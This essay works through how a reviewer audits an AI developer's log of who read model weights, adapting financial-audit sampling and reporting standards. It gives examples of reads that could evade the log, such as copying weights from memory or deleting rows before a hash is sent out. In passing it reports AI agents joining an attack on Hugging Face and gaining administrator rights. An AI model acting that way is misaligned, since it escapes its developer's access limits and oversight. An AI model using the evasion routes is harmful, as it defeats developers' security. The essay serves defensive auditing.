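### An audit programme

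1. Fix the claim. The reviewer and the developer write one sentence that a test could prove false, such as "In September 2026 only the 14 employees and three programs on the attached list read any stored copy of the weights of model M". They then define its terms. A read should include copying the file, taking a snapshot of the disk that holds it, and restoring it from a backup. Weights should include compressed and retrained versions, and any single part of a file that the developer has split between machines. PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, a standard for accountants who carry out procedures agreed with their clients, rules out undefined words such as "check" and "general review" because readers may interpret them differently.

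2. List every place that stores the weights. RAND has pointed out that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, which it cannot do with research ideas that spread through conversations and documents. In practice there may also be copies in backups, in research clusters and on the machines that serve customers. The reviewer starts from the developer's inventory and looks for places missing from it, using the cloud provider's bill, the records of which models engineers trained from which, and a search for files of about the right size.

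3. Find out which reads each place records. The reviewer asks an engineer to read a harmless test file by every route available, including an ordinary download, a copy to another store, a snapshot, a restored backup and an administrator's session on the machine itself. The reviewer then looks for the rows. Any route that leaves no row is a blind spot, and the final report has to list it.

4. Test the IT general controls over the log for the whole month, as a service auditor would. Who could switch logging off or delete rows matters most.

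5. Watch the extraction and take the file at once. Some rows may arrive late, so it is better to do this several days after the month ends.

6. Trace into the log from a record that the developer's log administrators cannot change. For the claim in step 1, the reviewer traces every item in that record, not a sample.

7. Vouch a sample of the log's rows to the approvals and other records that should support them.

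8. Ask for written representations last. Under AT Section 201, management might state that it has disclosed everything it knows that contradicts the claim and has made all relevant records available. By the end, the reviewer knows which questions the tests left open and can ask management to answer each of them in the letter. The letter cannot replace a test. If management refuses to sign, the reviewer should disclose the refusal or withdraw.

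Steps 2 and 3 take more work than their equivalents in a financial audit, where the ledger already gathers every account in one place. The usefulness of the later steps depends on them, because even a perfect match between two records of the main store is no evidence about a copy on a research machine that nobody listed.

### A month with 40,000 reads

In an invented example, a developer encrypts its weights, and each read requires a new key from a service run by an outside company. The service keeps its own record of every key it releases, and the developer's engineers cannot edit that record. In September, software that serves customers reads the weights 39,640 times, because it loads them whenever a machine starts, and employees read them 360 times. The developer's log has 39,999 rows for these 40,000 reads.

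Suppose the reviewer picks 100 of the 40,000 key releases at random and looks for each one in the log. The chance that the 100 include the missing read is 0.25 percent. With one missing item, the chance is the number checked divided by the total, so the reviewer would have to check 38,000 releases to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

| Key releases checked | Chance of finding a gap if 1 read is missing | Chance of finding a gap if 400 are missing |
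|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 20,000 | 50% | Practically 100% |
| 40,000 | 100% | 100% |

A sample is therefore likely to reveal a logging system that often fails but very unlikely to catch a single failure. If all 100 sampled releases have a matching row, the reviewer can say with 95 percent confidence that the log is missing less than 3 percent of the reads, which could still be nearly 1,200 reads.

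Ordinary audit practice would accept an even larger gap. PCAOB's sampling standard, AS 2315, lets an auditor choose how often a control can fail without changing the audit plan. It suggests 5 percent or less for a control on which the auditor relies heavily, and 10 percent or more if there is other evidence. If a sample of 59 items contains no errors, the upper bound on the failure rate is just under 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. A reviewer could therefore follow the standard, find no errors, and accept a log that lacks almost 2,000 reads.

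Matching all 40,000 releases takes a short program and a few minutes of computing. The program first tries to pair each release with a row for the same file and account, logged within two seconds of the release. This leaves 160 releases and 159 rows unpaired. The reviewer finds that one server's clock ran 90 seconds fast for part of a day. After correcting for this, the program pairs 159 of the releases with the 159 rows. The remaining release, which has no matching row, went to account B-07 at 03:12 on 17 September.

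The result depends on how the program pairs the items. The developer's systems read the weights about once every 65 seconds, so if the reviewer had widened the limit to two minutes and ignored the account names, the program could have paired the read missing from the log with the row for a neighbouring read. Comparing totals is an even weaker test. Here the totals would have differed by one, but if the log had also contained a duplicate row, both would have been 40,000.

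The reviewer now has to find out why the two records disagree. The logging service may have lost the row. But if B-07 belongs to an engineer who looks after backups and isn't on the list of 14, the claim is false unless the developer can establish that the key was never used. If B-07 belongs to someone on the list, the claim still stands, though the developer can no longer say that its log is complete. Under AS 2315, an auditor who cannot examine an item because its supporting documents are missing should consider whether to treat it as an error, and what the missing documents imply about the honesty of management or staff. Treating the missing row as an error would mean assuming that the holder of B-07 read the weights.

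Tracing every item in the key service's record finds every missing read only if that record is complete. The chance of finding a missing read is the fraction of the key record checked multiplied by the chance that the key service recorded the read. If the service loses 1 percent of its records at random, checking all the remaining records finds a missing read 99 percent of the time. That figure doesn't apply to a thief who deliberately avoids the service. The machines that serve customers hold decrypted weights in memory, and someone who copies them from there needs no new key. Neither record would then contain the copy, so comparing them would not reveal it.

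To look for a copy of that kind, the reviewer might check network traffic. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and normally never leave the developer's network. A transfer of two terabytes to an unfamiliar address in one night would be easy to notice. If the thief spread the transfer over 30 days, it would add about 67 gigabytes a day. For a developer that normally sends out 5,000 gigabytes a day, that is an increase of 1.3 percent, which probably wouldn't stand out.

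The reviewer then vouches the rows in the log. AS 2315 allows an auditor to divide items into similar groups and to examine every item for which sampling is too risky. Sampling is too risky for the 359 rows that record employees' reads, so the reviewer looks for an approval for each one. For the software's reads, comparing a random sample of 60 with the machines' startup records is enough to test whether the developer keeps those records properly. If all 60 agree, up to about 5 percent of the software rows could still lack a startup record. The reviewer can accept this because the evidence about who read the weights comes from the full match, which has already compared the account on each row with the key service's record.

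### Why a missing sale matters less than a missing read

Suppose a company made 40,000 sales in a month at an average of $5,000 each, for total revenue of $200 million, and its auditor can tolerate an error of $5 million in that total. One missing sale of average size changes the total by 0.0025 percent, so about 1,000 would have to be missing to reach the auditor's limit. A random sample of 300 sales would almost certainly include some of the missing ones, provided the auditor drew it from a source outside the sales records. Sampling works here because the harm grows with the number of errors.

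Audit sampling works partly because auditors can use the errors in a sample to estimate the errors in the rest. In an example in AS 2315, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for all 1,000. This kind of projection doesn't apply to stolen weights, because the first copy gives the thief the whole model and a second copy adds almost nothing for the same thief. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that the thief can also remove the model's safeguards by further training.

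Under AS 2315, auditors can accept the uncertainty of a sample when examining all the data would cost too much compared with the harm a wrong conclusion could do. Otherwise, they have to examine all of it. The standard says this is seldom necessary, which is true for paper sales invoices but not for a month of key releases, which a computer can match in minutes.

So a reviewer who applied the standards thoughtfully would not sample for this claim. The danger is that a reviewer would copy auditors' habits, such as a sample of 25, without the reasoning behind them. Sampling still works for questions whose answer is a rate, such as how often a second employee approves a read after it has happened instead of before.

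Examining everything removes only the risk that comes from sampling. It is no help if somebody copied the weights from memory.

### Where the comparison with financial audits breaks down

The 0.25 percent figure assumes that the log lost a row by accident. A person who deletes a row chooses which one, and may know what the reviewer plans to compare the log with. Financial auditors also face deliberate concealment, and they often miss it. But a large accounting fraud usually has to be kept going. Equity Funding had to invent more policies each year to pay for the old ones, and each one was another chance of discovery. Copying a file happens once, so it doesn't create those repeated chances. A test of a log at the two lower levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* would therefore be better at catching mistakes than deception.

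The comparison with financial auditing is closer for administrators who control the log, because financial auditors have the same problem with database administrators and address it by dividing duties. According to AS 2315, sampling generally doesn't apply to tests of divided duties. The reviewer should therefore examine the permissions of everyone who can reach the logging system, and at most developers that list is probably short enough to check in full.

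In a financial audit, managers may gain from recording a false sale, but an AI developer's managers have every reason not to want their weights stolen. Before a theft, they and the reviewer want the same thing. After a theft, managers may be tempted to hide it from customers, investors and governments, and they can order the log's administrators to help. The programme above is therefore good at detecting whether employees have deceived the company, but less good at detecting whether the company is deceiving the reviewer. For detecting deception by the company, only records that management cannot change, such as the key service's, are of much use, and a reviewer should receive them directly from the outside company.

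AI agents are a newer problem for auditors, who compare accounts with a staff list that doesn't include agents. An agent using an employee's account is logged under the employee's name, so a log could list only the 14 approved employees even if agents made most of the reads. Dividing duties also assumes that two people seldom agree to cheat, which is hard to assume of agents after so many of OpenAI's joined the attack on Hugging Face. If one agent asks for permission to read the weights and another copy of the same model grants it, that approval is worth much less than a second person's.

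A developer could make agents easier to audit by giving each one its own account, recording which employee started it, and requiring human approval for any read of the weights. A reviewer could then put agents' reads in the group to examine individually. None of this would help with an agent that gained administrator rights, as some of OpenAI's did.

Storage may also be split between a developer and its cloud provider. OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that it didn't distribute the weights of its unreleased models beyond itself and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, though the arrangement may have changed since. A reviewer invited by the developer can examine the developer's accounts, but the provider's own staff, who may be able to reach the machines, appear in the provider's records. As with any carved-out supplier,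 the reviewer would need the provider's SOC report. For weights, the reviewer would also need the provider's record of its employees' access to the developer's storage, which the provider may not want to hand over.

Under a note in AS 1105, the PCAOB's evidence standard, an auditor who receives evidence from a third party with restrictions or disclaimers should judge how they affect its reliability. Amazon's warning that its access logs may be missing records is such a disclaimer. A reviewer can still use a log like this, but not as the complete source in step 6.

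Finally, the log would help an intruder, so the developer may show it only on its premises. This difference is the easiest to manage, because the reviewer can bring the matching program there, run it, and leave with only the counts and the unmatched items. But a developer that controls the machine could change what the program reads. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes secure test environments in which the company cannot observe or influence the reviewer's work. Dividing the records among several teams would not work, because the person who matches the log with the key record needs both.

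### Strong controls, tamper-evident logs or attacks

There are at least three views of what would make a weight-access log trustworthy, and they lead reviewers to use their time differently.

One view is that the accounting method is good enough if the IT general controls are strong. BDO's advice on how controls affect the need for direct testing supports this view, although it concerns financial reports and not weights. There are good reasons to hold it. Controls operate throughout the month, while a test file is evidence about one moment. Good access controls also reduce how much reviewers need to establish from the log. If only 17 accounts can reach the weights, a missing row probably conceals access by one of them, and the reviewer can question 14 employees and examine three programs. RAND advised AI companies to reduce the number of people with authorised access, which would make the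 log easier to test as well as the weights harder to steal. Accountants also already know how to do this work.

The weakness is that the people who run the controls are among those the reviewer has to rule out, and their systems produce the evidence that the controls worked, such as the record of changes to the logging settings. Also, an auditor who concludes that controls are effective has only reasonable assurance, which leaves room for an occasional failure. This is enough to support the claim that the developer controls access to its weights well, but not the claim that nobody else read them.

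A different view is that no test of an ordinary log can be good enough, so developers should keep logs that reveal any tampering or that an outsider holds. The clearest example is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for tamper-evident logs at its highest level. Moschella's advice on protecting software release logs is a much milder version of the same idea.

The simplest tamper-evident log is a chain of codes, in which each row's code depends on the one before. This alone gives little protection from an administrator, who can delete a row and recalculate every later code so that the chain is still consistent. The developer therefore has to send the latest code to an outsider regularly. If it does so every hour, on the hour, an engineer who wants to erase the 03:12 read on 17 September has until 04:00. After that, the recalculated chain won't match the code the outsider holds, which the engineer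 cannot reach. Sending a code after every row reduces the 48 minutes to almost nothing. The outsider learns nothing useful about the rows from the codes.

If the outsider holds the rows themselves, the developer's staff cannot erase them afterwards, and the outsider can raise an alarm when rows stop arriving. The developer can encrypt the rows so that the outsider can store them but not read them. Neither arrangement helps detect a read that nobody recorded, because the outsider has only the rows that the developer sent.

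One way to reduce that gap is to have the storage system refuse to release the file until the outsider confirms that it has received the row. The key service in the September example works similarly, because nobody can decrypt the stored file without a release that the outside company records. With that design, the reviewer can spend less time searching for missing rows and more time checking whether every route to the weights requires this confirmation and whether anybody has changed the software that enforces it. However, if the connection to the outsider fails, the developer can't start new machines for its customers, so it would probably want two outsiders in case one was unavailable.

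The gate still runs on the developer's machines, so a reviewer who doubts the developer's honesty needs evidence that those machines run the software the developer claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several ways to provide this evidence for its highest level. One is hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what software a machine is running. Others are using open-source logging tools with mathematical proofs of correctness and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. These methods are expensive and, according to the paper, probably not feasible yet.

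The third view is that a reviewer learns more from attacking the system than from reading its records. RAND recommended that AI companies hire outside teams to imitate realistic attackers. It did not claim that these exercises should replace log audits, but there is a simple argument for doing so. Attackers look for access routes beyond the listed ones that a reviewer checks when testing a log. They can also test the log without its administrators knowing, by copying a decoy file at a known time. If the log has no row for that copy, it is incomplete, regardless of what samples or tests of controls show.

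*Securing AI Model Weights*, from Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, lists 38 meaningfully different ways of attacking weights. Suppose a log fails to record copies made in one of these ways, and a team has time to try ten chosen at random. The team has a 10 in 38 chance, or 26 percent, of trying the one that goes unrecorded. A skilled team would choose better than at random, but a state's intelligence service may know of methods that the team does not. A team's failure to make an unrecorded copy is therefore weaker evidence that the log is complete than a success would be that it is incomplete.

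Test attacks also provide little evidence about past thefts. A team that breaks in during October shows that a theft was possible, and perhaps that it would have left no row in the log, but not whether anybody stole the weights in September. Developers can also improve their defences just before an announced exercise.

The best support for a claim about who read the weights last month is probably a log that an outsider holds and that every read has to pass through. Strong controls are necessary to keep that arrangement in place, but if a developer has only strong controls, the reviewer still has to trust its administrators. Test attacks are most useful when they target the logging itself, which *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends at its highest level. The results can then guide the search of older records. If a team copies a decoy from a server's memory without leaving a row in the log,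 the reviewer knows to ask for every record of an administrator working on those servers in September.

### An opinion or a list of findings

Accountants can report on this work in several ways. In an examination, such as a SOC 2 engagement, the accountant gives an opinion with reasonable assurance, the same level as in a financial audit. In a review, the accountant gives a conclusion with limited assurance, based mainly on asking questions and comparing figures. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out a list of procedures and reports the result of each, without giving an opinion.

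Whether the accountant has to test the log's completeness depends on whether the developer buys an examination or a review. Under attestation standards the AICPA proposed in 2026, accountants would have to obtain evidence of the accuracy and completeness of information in an examination but not in a review, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*. The proposals would take effect in June 2029, though firms could adopt them earlier, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards*. A review would then be nearly worthless for a weight-access log, because a developer could publish one without anyone having asked whether rows were missing.

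| | Examination | Review | Agreed-upon procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reader gets | An opinion, with reasonable assurance | A conclusion, with limited assurance | Procedures and findings, with no opinion |
| Evidence that the log is complete | Required under the 2026 proposals | Not required under the 2026 proposals | Only if the agreed list includes a test for it |
| One missing read in 40,000 | Affects the opinion if it is material to the claim | Affects the conclusion if it is material and the accountant learns of it | Reported, unless the parties agreed to ignore errors of that size |

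In an examination, the accountant chooses the tests and takes responsibility for whether they are enough, so a reader who knows nothing about key services can rely on the opinion. That makes an examination a sensible choice for a statement about the developer's controls over its log. It is much harder to imagine an accountant honestly giving an opinion on the statement that nobody else read the weights, because the accountant would need reasonable assurance that no unrecorded read took place by any route, including routes nobody has thought of.

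In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant doesn't have to go beyond the evidence. Under the PCAOB's AT Section 201, the accountant must report every finding, whatever its size, unless the parties have set a limit and the report describes it. The accountant may not give negative assurance, such as a statement that nothing suggested a problem. Findings also have to be precise. In one of the standard's examples, an accountant who has traced outstanding cheques to a bank statement should report that all of them cleared except those listed, not that "nothing came to my attention".

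The main objection to this form of report is that somebody other than the accountant decides whether the procedures are enough. Under AT Section 201, the parties who will use the report take that responsibility, and only they may use it, which would be awkward for a claim addressed to the public. According to Grant Thornton's *AICPA issues standard on agreed-upon procedures*, the AICPA dropped the rule about responsibility from its own standard in December 2019 and also allowed the procedures to develop during the engagement. The second change helps with a log because a reviewer often learns of a new storage location halfway through. A developer could still choose procedures that were sure to find nothing, for example by asking the accountant to vouch 25 rows and trace none.

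The IAASB, which writes international auditing standards, provides a partial safeguard in its *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020). Accountants must not accept work if they know of anything that makes the procedures inappropriate for the purpose of the work. An accountant who knew that the purpose was to find out whether anyone else had read the weights should refuse a job limited to vouching 25 rows. The standard also defines findings as factual results that someone else could verify, and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. A reviewer who isn't an accountant can't claim to follow either standard but can easily write a report in the same form.

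For the invented September, a reviewer could truthfully sign this sentence:

> The key company recorded 40,000 key releases from 1 to 30 September 2026 (UTC) and sent us the records directly. We compared all of them with the 39,999 rows that we watched the developer extract from its log for the same period. Every release had a matching row except one, to account B-07 at 03:12 on 17 September, which the developer could not explain. We did not test for reads that needed no new key, and we give no opinion on whether anyone else read the weights.

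If the log had contained all 40,000 rows, the reviewer could replace the part of the sentence about B-07 with a statement that every release had a matching row and went to an account on the agreed list. The last part of the sentence would have to stay, because the comparison would still not cover a copy taken from a server's memory.

AT Section 201 forbids a reviewer from writing "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that anyone else read the weights" in this kind of report, though a developer might prefer that wording. The rule makes sense because a reviewer who had examined no records could truthfully sign that sentence. The standard also requires the reviewer to report relevant matters learned outside the agreed procedures. If an engineer mentions in passing that somebody copied the weights to a laptop in September, the reviewer has to include this in the report, even though none of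 the procedures involved laptops.
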